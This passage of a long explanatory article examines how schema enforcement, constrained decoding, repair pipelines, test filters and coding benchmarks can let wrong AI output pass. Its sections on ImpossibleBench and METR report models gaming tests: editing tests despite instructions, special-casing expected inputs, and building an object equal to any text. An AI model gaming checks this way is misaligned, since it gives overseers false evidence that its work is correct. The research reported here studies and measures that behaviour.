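| Invalid | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| Right answer, valid or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |

Enforcing the schema lowered accuracy by 8.7 points if a right answer in broken JSON counts as right. If such an answer counts as wrong, as in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the loss was only 1 point, within the margin of error. This scoring choice may explain much of the disagreement between studies.

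The mask also changed which errors a developer could see. Without it, a parser would have rejected 38.5 percent of the outputs, and the system could have retried them or asked for help. With the mask, the parser rejected nothing, so a developer who watched only its error rate would have thought the system made no errors. Undetected errors had in fact risen from about half of all outputs to almost nine in ten.

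Another of Ray's experiments is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Its JSON was valid every time, whether the prompt alone asked for JSON or a mask enforced the schema. But 91.5 percent of the entries were right with the prompt alone, and only 48.0 percent with the mask. Of the 104 wrong entries with the mask, 102 had only the duration wrong. In one, a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one.

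A mask that removes only invalid tokens shouldn't do this. If the model's outputs were already valid, the mask had almost nothing to remove, so something else must have differed between the runs. The engine may have allowed fewer ways of writing the same entry than the validator did, for example only one order of fields or one style of spacing. A specific fault like this would fit with nearly all the errors being in one field. Ray also found that the accuracy of one model, SmolLM2, depended on which of two engines enforced the schema.

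The experiment is therefore weak evidence that masking in general damages reasoning, but good evidence that a particular engine can damage a product. Errors caused by the engine would look like the model's own, and a validator wouldn't catch them.

Researchers on both sides of the dispute recommend much the same design, in which the model reasons in ordinary text and the constraint applies only to the final answer. In a smaller test by Ray, four models got 40.7 percent right this way, compared with 26.8 percent when the schema allowed only an answer.

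### When the guarantee of validity fails

Constrained decoding guarantees valid output only if the engine implements the schema correctly. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from real software and tested six systems on most of them. They counted a schema as covered if the system accepted it and the output complied with it. They tested the open engines with a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

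On simple schemas for function calls, the model's output complied 90 percent of the time without a constrained decoding engine and between 93 and 96 percent with one. On schemas with 100 to 500 fields, it complied 13 percent of the time without an engine. The Guidance engine raised this to 41 percent, while Outlines lowered it to 3 percent, largely because it often ran out of time. A product that used Outlines for such schemas would have made the model look less capable than it was.

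OpenAI's own system covered only 9 percent of these large schemas. It rejected the rest at the start, but its output complied with every schema it accepted. A developer needs to know whether an advertised figure refers to coverage, which was 9 percent, or to compliance on accepted schemas, which was 100 percent.

Some engines are also too strict and exclude valid outputs, which can prevent a model from giving a right answer. Others are too loose and allow invalid ones. XGrammar, a popular engine, let through invalid output at least once in 38 of the 45 categories in the official test suite for JSON Schema. If the model writes valid JSON anyway, nobody notices that the engine wasn't enforcing the rule.

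The alternative to constrained decoding is to let the model write freely, check the output with an ordinary validator, and send back any error messages. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (2025) compared the two approaches on 9,558 real schemas. Popular constrained decoders covered as few as 50 percent of them, while validation with feedback covered 95 percent and typically took an extra one to three seconds per schema. The decoders covered fewer partly because many rely on grammars that can't express every rule in a schema, such as a requirement that all items in a list be different.

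### Wrong values in valid output

Even a perfect engine checks only what the schema specifies. A schema can require a whole number for the length of a meeting, but 30 and 180 minutes both pass, whichever the customer asked for. OpenAI warned in its announcement that models could still make mistakes in the values.

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how common such mistakes are. They gave 21 models a passage, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the answer with a reference. On text passages, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced JSON that matched the schema 99.97 percent of the time, but only about 82.5 percent of its values were right, and 48.6 percent of its answers were right in every field. GLM-4.7 got the most values right, at 83.0 percent. On meeting transcripts, the highest share of values any model got right was 23.7 percent.

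These figures probably make the models look worse than they are. The scoring required an exact match, so "USA" counted as wrong if the reference had "United States", and so did the right items in a different order. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning where they could, and none of the models is among the leading models of late 2026. Still, some of the errors were real and hard to spot. In one meeting, the speakers said a product's target market was people aged 15 to 35, and a model recorded "25 to 35".

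The main tests put the schema in the prompt without enforcing it. Singh and colleagues repeated the meeting transcript test with enforcement for three models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of valid answers rose from 86.0 to 95.6 percent, and its share of correct values rose from 23.7 to 27.0 percent. But an invalid answer scored zero for all its values, so having more valid answers raised the share of correct values. Among valid answers alone, about 28 percent of values were correct both with and without enforcement. The other two models show the same pattern, so enforcement changed how many answers were valid but hardly affected their accuracy.

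Errors like these matter more when a program acts on the output. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested four open models on 300 restaurant orders. Each model had to turn a customer's request into JSON and decide whether to accept the order, reject it as unsafe or ask a question. The menu was small, and a program could check whether each answer was right.

| Model | Valid, not enforced | Valid, enforced | Right, not enforced | Right, enforced | Unsafe or impossible order accepted, enforced |
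|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 100% | 83.0% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7% | 100% | 31.7% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% | 100% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.7% | 100% | 0% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

With enforcement, all four models produced valid orders every time, but the share of correct orders ranged from 2 to 81 percent. The scoring was so strict that a model could fail by leaving out a default size, so the last column is a better guide to the danger. It counts orders that the model accepted even though they conflicted with an allergy or a diet, or asked for something that wasn't on the menu.

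Enforcing the schema made some models safer. Llama wrongly accepted 13.3 percent of orders without enforcement and 8.3 percent with it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But no schema of this type could catch the errors that remained. For example, when a customer said, "I'm allergic to peanuts. Get me satay noodles," Gemma accepted the order in valid JSON.

Li recommends a second check that compares each order with the menu and the safety rules before the order reaches the kitchen. If an order fails a safety rule, the system should ask the customer instead of correcting the order itself. Li also advises developers to store the model's output alongside the checker's decision, which would preserve a record of how often the model was wrong.

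## Code that is filtered and repaired before the user sees it

Developers can check generated code more thoroughly than most text because they can compile, run and test it. Products that write code often use several such checks in a row. One such product is v0, from the web-hosting company Vercel. The user describes a website in a chat, and v0 writes the code and shows the site in a preview window.

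### From request to preview

Vercel's *How we made v0 an effective coding agent* describes the steps between the model writing code and the user seeing it. Suppose a user asks for a page with an AI chat assistant, a list of recent orders and the Vercel logo at the top.

If v0 detects signs that a request involves AI, it adds a description of the current version of the AI SDK, Vercel's library for building AI features, to the prompt before the model writes anything. Models learn from code written before their training ended, so without this description they may call functions from an older version. The model can also search folders of example code that Vercel has put together by hand.

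As the model writes, a layer called LLM Suspense edits the text on its way to the user. For the logo, the model might write

`import { VercelLogo } from 'lucide-react'`

to load an icon from a popular collection. The collection has no such icon. It changes every week, so models often name icons that have been dropped or never existed. v0 looks for the real icon whose name is closest in meaning and rewrites the line:

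`import { Triangle as VercelLogo } from 'lucide-react'`

The rest of the program still refers to `VercelLogo`, which now draws a triangle. The replacement takes less than a tenth of a second, and the user never sees the original line.

Other errors involve several files or the structure of the whole program, so v0 waits to fix them until the model has finished. For example, the list of orders might use a function called `useQuery`, which works only inside a component called `QueryClientProvider`. A program checks whether that component is there. If it isn't, a small model that Vercel trained on earlier outputs decides where to add it. Other repairs complete the project's list of required packages or fix common mistakes in the code. They take less than a quarter of a second.

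The user then sees a working page, even though the model named an icon that doesn't exist and left out a component. Retries at least cause a delay and use more computing power, but these repairs are too fast for anyone to notice a delay.

### What "error-free" means

Vercel counts a generation as successful if the preview shows a working website instead of an error or a blank screen. The triangle was a good repair because Vercel's logo is a triangle. If the user had asked for a local bakery's logo, the closest icon might have been a cake, and the generation would still have counted as successful.

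In 2025, Vercel's *Introducing the v0 composite model family* compared v0 with ordinary models on common web development tasks. One version, v0-1.5-md, produced error-free code 93.87 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4, the Anthropic model inside it, did so 64.71 percent of the time on its own. If Sonnet 4 made errors equally often inside v0, the rest of the system prevented or repaired about five in six of them.

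Vercel was describing its own product, using tests it had designed for the kind of work v0 specialises in. The tests also seem to have included only about 50 tasks, since 64.71 percent is 33 out of 51. Even so, a gap of 29 points is too large to be luck. The larger version, v0-1.5-lg, scored 89.80 percent, about 4 points below the smaller one. Vercel calls this a common trade-off in scaling models, but the difference could come from two tasks.

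In a later account of v0, Vercel gives a much lower raw error rate, saying that code from language models can have errors "as often as 10% of the time". It also says that v0's pipeline can raise success rates by a double-digit amount. If 90 percent of raw generations already worked, even perfect repairs could add only 10 points. The 10 percent may describe newer models, or everyday requests instead of test tasks. Vercel doesn't explain why this figure is lower than the earlier one, so neither reliably estimates how often v0's current model is wrong.

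The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the repairs from that of the added documentation, which can make a large difference by itself. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* tested a coding agent on new features of Next.js, Vercel's framework for building websites. The agent passed 53 percent of the tasks without documentation and 100 percent when a file in the project listed where to find the relevant documentation. Vercel had chosen features missing from the models' training data, so documentation probably helps less on ordinary tasks. But the result shows that some of the errors came from outdated knowledge, and that the agent could use the new features once it could read about them.

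Without documentation, the agent's code built in 84 percent of cases but passed the tests in 63 percent. So about a quarter of the programs that built had errors that the build didn't detect.

Security faults are especially easy to miss in a preview. In Next.js, anyone who visits a site can read the settings whose names start with `NEXT_PUBLIC_`. Vercel's *When code is written by AI, secure defaults must be the foundation* warns that models put database passwords and other secrets in these settings. The page still works, but its source code exposes the secrets. Other common faults are private data in logs and parts of a site that answer requests without checking who sent them.

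Vercel uses separate checks for these faults, and reports that v0 blocked more than 17,000 deployments in July 2025 because of exposed secrets. That figure only includes errors that were caught, so it doesn't show how many got through. A check for secrets also wouldn't detect a mistake in how a shop adds up its prices. Vercel trained its repair model to reduce the types of error it tracks, so a fault of another type could pass through every step.

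### Tests that survived Meta's filters

v0 keeps most of what the model writes and repairs the rest. Meta's TestGen-LLM discarded nearly everything. Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, describe how the company used it on Instagram and Facebook code in late 2023. The tool asked language models to write unit tests, which are short programs that run one piece of an app and check the result.

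Each new test had to get through three filters. It had to build with the rest of the code, pass five times in a row, and raise coverage by running at least one line of the app that no existing test ran. The repeated runs were meant to screen out tests that pass only sometimes.

After engineers had used an early version on Instagram code, Meta ran an experiment on 86 test classes (groups of related tests). The models wrote at least one test that built for 75 percent of the classes, at least one that also passed reliably for 57 percent, and at least one that also raised coverage for 25 percent. The paper's abstract presents these figures as shares of the tests themselves, which makes the models look far more reliable than they were, because each class could get many attempts and only one had to succeed.

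Counting every attempt gives a very different result. During deployment, about 4 percent of attempts got through all three filters (490 of 8,996 on Facebook code and 831 of 23,535 on Instagram code).

Engineers reviewed only tests that had passed the filters, and Meta reports that they accepted 73 percent. This figure seems to leave out 72 proposed changes to Facebook code that nobody reviewed or that Meta withdrew. If you include them, engineers accepted 196 of 339 proposals, or 58 percent.

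At Meta's 73 percent acceptance rate, an engineer who reviewed 1,000 of these tests would accept about 730. If the same standard applied to every test that survived the filters, only about 30 of every 1,000 raw attempts would both survive and be accepted, so the system looked about 25 times as reliable as the models inside it.

The raw figure somewhat understates the models' competence. A test that builds and passes but adds no coverage may still be correct, and new coverage became harder to find as tests accumulated. A test that fails may have exposed a real bug, but TestGen-LLM couldn't distinguish a bug in the app from a mistake in the test, so it discarded the test in either case.

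The filters also let some bad tests through. In one, the model had left a "TODO" comment in place of the assertion, the line that compares the actual result with the expected one. The test built, passed every time and ran code that no other test had run, but it could hardly ever have failed. An engineer noticed and rejected it.

Engineers' approval isn't a fully independent measure of quality either. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), also from Meta, reports that engineers were more willing to accept tests they considered irrelevant if those tests raised coverage, the same measure that the last filter used.

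*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has kept using and updating TestGen-LLM. Meta has also built ACH, a tool that plants bugs in code and writes tests that detect them (*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, 2025).

The 2026 work examines whether failing tests can be useful. If a test passes on the current code but fails on a proposed change, the change may have broken something. Becker and colleagues first looked at failing tests that ACH had produced as a by-product, and found that only 0.2 percent of them passed on the code before the change. By discarding such tests, Meta had therefore missed few chances to catch new bugs, although a test that fails both before and after a change could still reveal an old one.

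Tests that the models wrote for a particular code change did better. In the most successful method, a model guesses what the change is for, lists ways it could go wrong and writes tests for those risks. Becker and colleagues studied 22,126 generated tests and used automatic assessors, some of them language models, to filter out likely false alarms. They contacted engineers about 41 test failures. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures.

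In this case, only about one in five of the results engineers saw was right, compared with about three in four for TestGen-LLM. Showing them the results was still worthwhile, because they could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes and a missed bug could have done serious damage.

### Code that has to compile

A developer can also apply a check while the model is still writing. In TypeScript, every value has a type, such as number or text, and the compiler rejects a program that passes a number to a function that needs text. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found that about 94 percent of the compile errors in their models' TypeScript broke type rules. Only 6 percent broke the grammar, so a check during writing that enforces only grammar would prevent few of the errors.

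An ordinary compiler expects a complete program. The researchers therefore wrote a checker that follows unfinished code, keeps track of each variable's type, and works out whether the code could still become a program that compiles. In one task, the model had written

`parseInt(num`

where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs text. Left alone, CodeLlama 34B, an open model from Meta, continued with `, 10)`. This is grammatical, but it passes a number where text belongs. The checker rejects it and searches for operations that turn a number into text. It finds that `.toString()` would work, so it allows the model to write that, and the model does.

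Across six open models, compile errors fell by an average of about 75 percent on HumanEval and 52 percent on MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. The number of programs that passed the tests rose by only 3.5 percent.

Those percentages exaggerate the gap, because most programs compiled anyway and could not benefit. Counting programs is fairer. Each model wrote 636 for HumanEval, and the last column is calculated from the published pass rates.

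| Model | Compile errors, unconstrained | Compile errors, constrained | Extra programs that compile | Extra programs that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 44 | 59 | 7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 | 13 | 32 | 11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 2 | 13 | 11 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 26 | 5 | 21 | 14 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 28 | 58 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 2 | 15 | 14 |

The constraint made 198 more programs compile, and about 72 of them (36 percent) worked. Among the programs that compiled without help, about 62 percent worked. Compiling was a weak sign of correctness in both groups. Even a program that passes the tests can be wrong.

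Nearly all of the programs rescued for Qwen2.5 32B worked, so its compile errors were mostly slips in otherwise sound code. For Gemma 2 2B, however, 52 of the 59 rescued programs compiled but did the wrong thing. A compiler would have rejected those 52 programs without the constraint, which would have let them reach users of a product that checked only whether code compiled.

One example shows why the constraint can't do more. DeepSeek Coder wrote a correct loop to find a number's largest divisor but didn't specify what to return if the loop found nothing, which TypeScript requires. The constraint made the model add another statement, and it correctly wrote `return 1`, but the checker would also have accepted `return 7`.

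### Code that has to run

Some products need code that both compiles and runs without errors. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) describes a dungeon game built at Netflix in which a model writes new skills and magical effects during play. No programmer sees the code before it runs, so an error could crash the game.

Their checker enforces types and allows only variables and game functions that exist. The scripts are in a restricted version of the language Lua, in which functions can't call themselves and lists can't grow. The game also stops every `while` loop after 100 rounds. The researchers prove that, with these restrictions, any script the model finishes will run to its end without an error.

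That guarantee doesn't mean the skill makes sense. If the model wrote a healing spell with an endless loop, the loop would stop after 100 rounds. The game wouldn't freeze, but the player might get far too much health, and the mistake would look like an odd piece of game design.

The researchers therefore measured quality separately, by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each set of skills for the quality of its code and how well it matched its description. Each method produced 80 sets. The constrained model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, scored 90 or more on 33 of its sets when it had a chance to correct errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writing without constraints, did so on 38. The constrained model had the highest success rate, but Claude, which was grading its own work, had more high-scoring sets.

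The constrained model failed only when it didn't finish. In those cases, the checker had left it with continuations it would rarely have generated, and the model repeated the same text until it reached the 1,500-token limit.

### When the check is stricter than the language

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, found the same problem in TypeScript. They tested the type checker from Mündler and colleagues with the same six models. Mündler and colleagues had let each model write freely and used the checker only when the result didn't compile, but Biagiola and colleagues applied it to every program.

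The models then did worse with the constraint than without it in nearly every setting. On HumanEval, at a temperature of 0.1, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3 percent of the problems without the constraint and 72.3 percent with it. Even the share of its programs that compiled fell, from 98.1 to 90.9 percent, partly because some constrained attempts ran out of time or tokens.

The checker covers only part of TypeScript. For example, TypeScript lets a program call a function that appears further down, but the checker doesn't. The checker would have rejected 982 (23 percent) of 4,231 programs by Gemma 2 2B that compiled.

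One of these programs had to count even and odd palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. Without the constraint, the model called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined it correctly at the bottom of the program. With the constraint, it could write `is`, but the checker blocked the rest of the name because the function didn't exist yet. The model completed the word as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers, like the `matrix_power` program in the last section. Someone who saw only that program might conclude that the model couldn't test for a palindrome.

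The researchers also tested TOML, a configuration file format simple enough for a checker to cover its whole grammar. With the full grammar, Gemma 2 2B's share of exactly correct files rose from 31.3 to 48.1 percent. The researchers then banned the optional space before an equals sign, so that the model had to write `foo= 1` instead of `foo = 1`. The two mean the same thing, but the larger Qwen3-Coder-Next's share fell from 62.5 to 1.9 percent, mostly because it ran out of time.

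Training a model to satisfy the checker only partly helped. After this training, Qwen2.5 32B's constrained score on HumanEval rose from 72.3 to 77.6 percent, still below its unconstrained score. Gemma 2 2B's unconstrained score fell from 35.7 to 32.8 percent. The training rewarded programs that the checker accepted, whether or not they solved the problem.

For a product, it is safer to apply the constraint only after a program fails to compile, as in the original study. Programs that already compile then reach the user unchanged, even if they use features that the checker doesn't support.

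### The same model somewhere else

Vercel offered "v0-1.5-md" to programmers as a model, but the name referred to the whole pipeline. Vercel's *Cursor* explained how to add it to the list of models in Cursor, a code editor. According to Agno's *Vercel v0*, Vercel has since closed the service that provided v0-1.5-md. A programmer who switched to Claude Sonnet 4 in the same editor would have kept the base model but lost v0's documentation and repairs. On Vercel's own tests, v0-1.5-md scored 93.87 percent and Sonnet 4 alone scored 64.71 percent, though Cursor may have supplied some help of its own.

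The repairs also don't carry over to other kinds of programming. A tool that replaces missing web icons can't help with a Python script. *v0-1.0-md*, Vercel's page about an earlier version, recommends general-purpose models for work outside web development.

Documentation is easier to use across different editors. Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* tested coding agents on 21 tasks in March 2026, with and without the framework's documentation. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 71 to 100 percent, and Kimi K2.5's from 19 to 52 percent. New Next.js projects now include a file that directs agents to the documentation, so many editors can use it. A developer with an older project or a different framework may have no such file and would see more of the model's outdated knowledge.

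Results also vary with the tool that runs the model. On an earlier set of 50 Next.js tasks, Factory lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 42 percent in Anthropic's Claude Code and 56 percent in Factory's own tool, Droid. Blackbox AI's *Next.js AI Model Performance Evaluations* reports 60 percent for the same model in Blackbox's tool. Both companies were advertising their products, and with only 50 tasks, some of the difference could be luck.

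The programming language matters as well, because models have seen much more code in some languages than in others. Mündler and colleagues cite tests from around the start of 2025 in which 27 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Rust programs failed to compile. In OCaml and Haskell, which are less common, the failure rate was 40 to 60 percent for every model tested.

Newer models depend less on this kind of help, at least for web development. Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations* covers a different web framework and reports first-try success separately from overall success. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both complete 97 percent of tasks on the first try and 100 percent overall. GPT-6.2 Astra reaches 97 percent overall but only 84 percent on the first try, so a user who saw only its final results would miss most of its first-try failures.

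## Tests and specifications that accept wrong code

A test can catch errors that a compiler misses, such as wrong output, but only if its specification rules them out. Suppose a developer wants a function that sorts numbers and specifies that "the output list is in order". A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order.

The developer could add that the output must be as long as the input, but a list of zeros would still pass. What's missing is that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. For the input [3, 1, 3], the three specifications give these results:

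| Output | In order | In order, same length | In order, same numbers equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| [] | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| [0, 0, 0] | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| [1, 1, 3] | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| [1, 3, 3] | accepted | accepted | accepted |

The last specification allows exactly one output for each input. Tests based on it can still miss errors because they try only some inputs. A function that drops duplicates will pass if none of the test lists contains a repeated number.

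*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a case of an incomplete specification. The task was to write a program that simulates a moving fluid, which normally means dividing space into a grid and calculating the flow at each point. A 134-line program with no grid got full marks. It used exact formulas for the test flows, which the task description provided, and reported zero for one measure of error without calculating it. The three strongest models in the study did write real simulations, but their scores weren't evidence of this because the task didn't require a real simulation.

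Gaps like this turn up in many tests of AI agents. *Veritas* (2026) ran faulty outputs through the official checks of several benchmarks. One check scored lists of genes without penalizing wrong ones. In 24 of 146 tasks in the benchmark τ²-bench, an agent that did nothing would have passed the part of the check that compares databases. Other benchmarks did better. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, *Veritas* confirmed that a defective output could pass in only 6 of 66 tasks.

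### How coding agents use tests

A coding agent usually works in a loop. The model writes code, the harness runs the tests and adds any failure messages to the prompt, and the model revises the code. The loop ends when the tests pass or the agent runs out of attempts.

Suppose a test expects `sort([3, 1, 2])` to return `[1, 2, 3]`, but the code returns the list unchanged. The failure message shows both lists. The model could fix the sorting code or add a line that returns `[1, 2, 3]` whenever the input is `[3, 1, 2]`. Either change passes the test, so the loop ends with whichever the model tries first.

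Revising code until it passes the tests favours shortcuts most when the problem is hard. Suppose each revision has a 4 percent chance of producing a shortcut that passes. If it also has a 40 percent chance of producing a real solution, about 9 percent of the programs that pass will be shortcuts. If the chance of a real solution is only 2 percent, two thirds will be. This can happen without the model intending to deceive, because the loop keeps any program that passes.

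### Why more attempts don't make a weak model strong

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of weak tests on plain retries, in which the model doesn't see why it failed. For each model, they collected at least 200 solutions to every HumanEval problem and 50 to every MBPP problem. They checked these with the original tests, then ran the ones that passed through the many additional tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They counted a solution as right only if it passed those too.

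On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems, more than a tenth of the solutions that passed the original tests were wrong. One problem asks for all the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Passing solutions from weaker models were more likely to be wrong than those from stronger models.

Retries don't lower the error rate among accepted answers, so if a quarter of a weak model's accepted answers are wrong, its accuracy can't rise above 75 percent. A stronger model that is right 80 percent of the time on its first attempt will stay ahead. Several models in the study couldn't have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

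Stroebl and colleagues also describe Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in simplified terms that allow the limit to be calculated. About 58 percent of the HumanEval problems are easy for it, and it gets them right 87 percent of the time. The other 42 percent are hard, and it gets them right 13 percent of the time. The tests accept every right solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table shows the results calculated from these figures.

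| Attempts allowed | Right | Wrong but accepted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 5.0% |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% |

Later attempts go mainly to the hard problems, so from the third attempt on, retries add more wrong answers than right ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If the harm is ten times the good, the system shouldn't use the model at all.

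The researchers found similar limits with the actual solutions. When they set the penalty for a wrong answer at four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. For some models, though, the share of wrong answers rose slowly, and more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was small.

The limit depends on the tests as much as on the model. If the tests in this example accepted only 1 percent of wrong solutions, Llama could reach about 97 percent with unlimited attempts.

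### Passing patches on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has been one of the most widely used benchmarks for coding agents. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent reads a description of a real problem and writes a *patch*, a change to the project's code. The patch counts as a solution if it passes hidden tests. The project's developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so they had little reason to anticipate mistakes someone else might make.

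Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches from three agents that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers also ran the rest of each project's tests, 7.8 percent of these patches failed.

They then had a language model look for tests on which a patch and the developers' fix behaved differently. It found such tests for 29.6 percent of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6 percent of them certainly wrong. Counting both kinds of failure, they estimated that 11 percent of all passing patches were wrong.

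One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. When a certain setting was off, SymPy rejected ordinary points because it mistakenly detected imaginary numbers in their coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary numbers whenever the setting was off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but SymPy now also accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, retested 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents. They had GPT-5 write tests for parts of the code that the original tests had missed. GPT-5 also wrote deliberately faulty patches, and when one passed, it wrote a new test to catch it. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, about 20 percent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it from first place to fifth.

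The true share of wrong patches may be somewhat lower. The researchers had to correct the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required details specific to the developers' own fix. Without those tasks, the new tests reject about 15 percent of the patches. Some of the other rejections are debatable. For instance, 25 patches failed because they couldn't handle a database password stored as a number instead of text, which the paper's summary of the task doesn't mention.

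Developers also care about qualities that tests don't measure, such as readability. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches written by AI models. The maintainers also reviewed human patches that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68 percent of the human patches. METR adjusted for this and still concluded in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

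The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to solve the problem or for breaking other code, but others for poor style, so not all of the rejected half gave wrong results. Unlike a human programmer, the models had no chance to respond to the reviews. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, mainly for reasons other than tests accepting wrong code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 couldn't solve consistently. In 59.4 percent of them, the tests or task description had serious flaws, most of which caused the tests to reject correct solutions.

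The other reason was that some of the answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't in the task description. The model's written reasoning shows that it got the parameter from a later version of the software, which it had seen in training. Its patch passed partly because of this, so the pass is weaker evidence of how well it programs.

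OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken. In 9.4 percent of the tasks, the problem human reviewers cited most often was weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI's AI-assisted review put that figure at 4.1 percent. In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. The leading systems solve almost all the tasks in the new version.

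### Tests that contradict the task

It is often hard to tell whether a wrong patch comes from an honest mistake or from an attempt to satisfy the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this ambiguity by making the tests contradict the task. For example, the task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to return false for 7. The researchers told the models not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. Any code that passes therefore violates the specification, so the ideal score is zero.

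In one version, the researchers changed one expected result. In another, they added a test that contradicted an existing one, so that no ordinary program could pass both. On tasks adapted from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time in the first version and 54 percent in the second. On short programming problems with one changed result, it passed 2.9 percent of the time.

Some models edited the tests despite the instructions. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted the test's calls to a function and changed the result on the second call. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any text, so it matched both words when a test compared it with two different ones.

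Pass rates depended heavily on the harness. Letting models submit several times and see which tests had failed raised their average pass rate on the ordinary tasks from 80 to 83 percent, but also raised it on the contradictory ones from 33 to 38 percent. When agents could stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent. Hiding the tests reduced the pass rate on contradictory tasks to almost zero but made the agents worse at ordinary ones.

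On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92 percent of the time with a loose prompt and 1 percent with the strictest one. A developer who tried only one prompt could badly misjudge how the model behaves.

Every task in these experiments was impossible, so the 76 percent rate doesn't measure how often GPT-5 exploits tests in normal work, though it does sometimes. Zhong and colleagues used other models to look for suspicious behaviour in runs on ordinary tasks. In most of the flagged runs they read, the model doing the task had edited the tests or written code just to pass them.

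The problem persists in newer models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating.

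### When the check is exact

In some fields, a check can catch every error. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a mathematical proof against the rules of logic. If it accepts no wrong proofs, every proof it accepts is correct, however many attempts it rejects.

A recent example comes from the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. It concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, two points that are close enough together never land in the same place. The conjecture implied that two points far apart couldn't land in the same place either.

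In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. With u = 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

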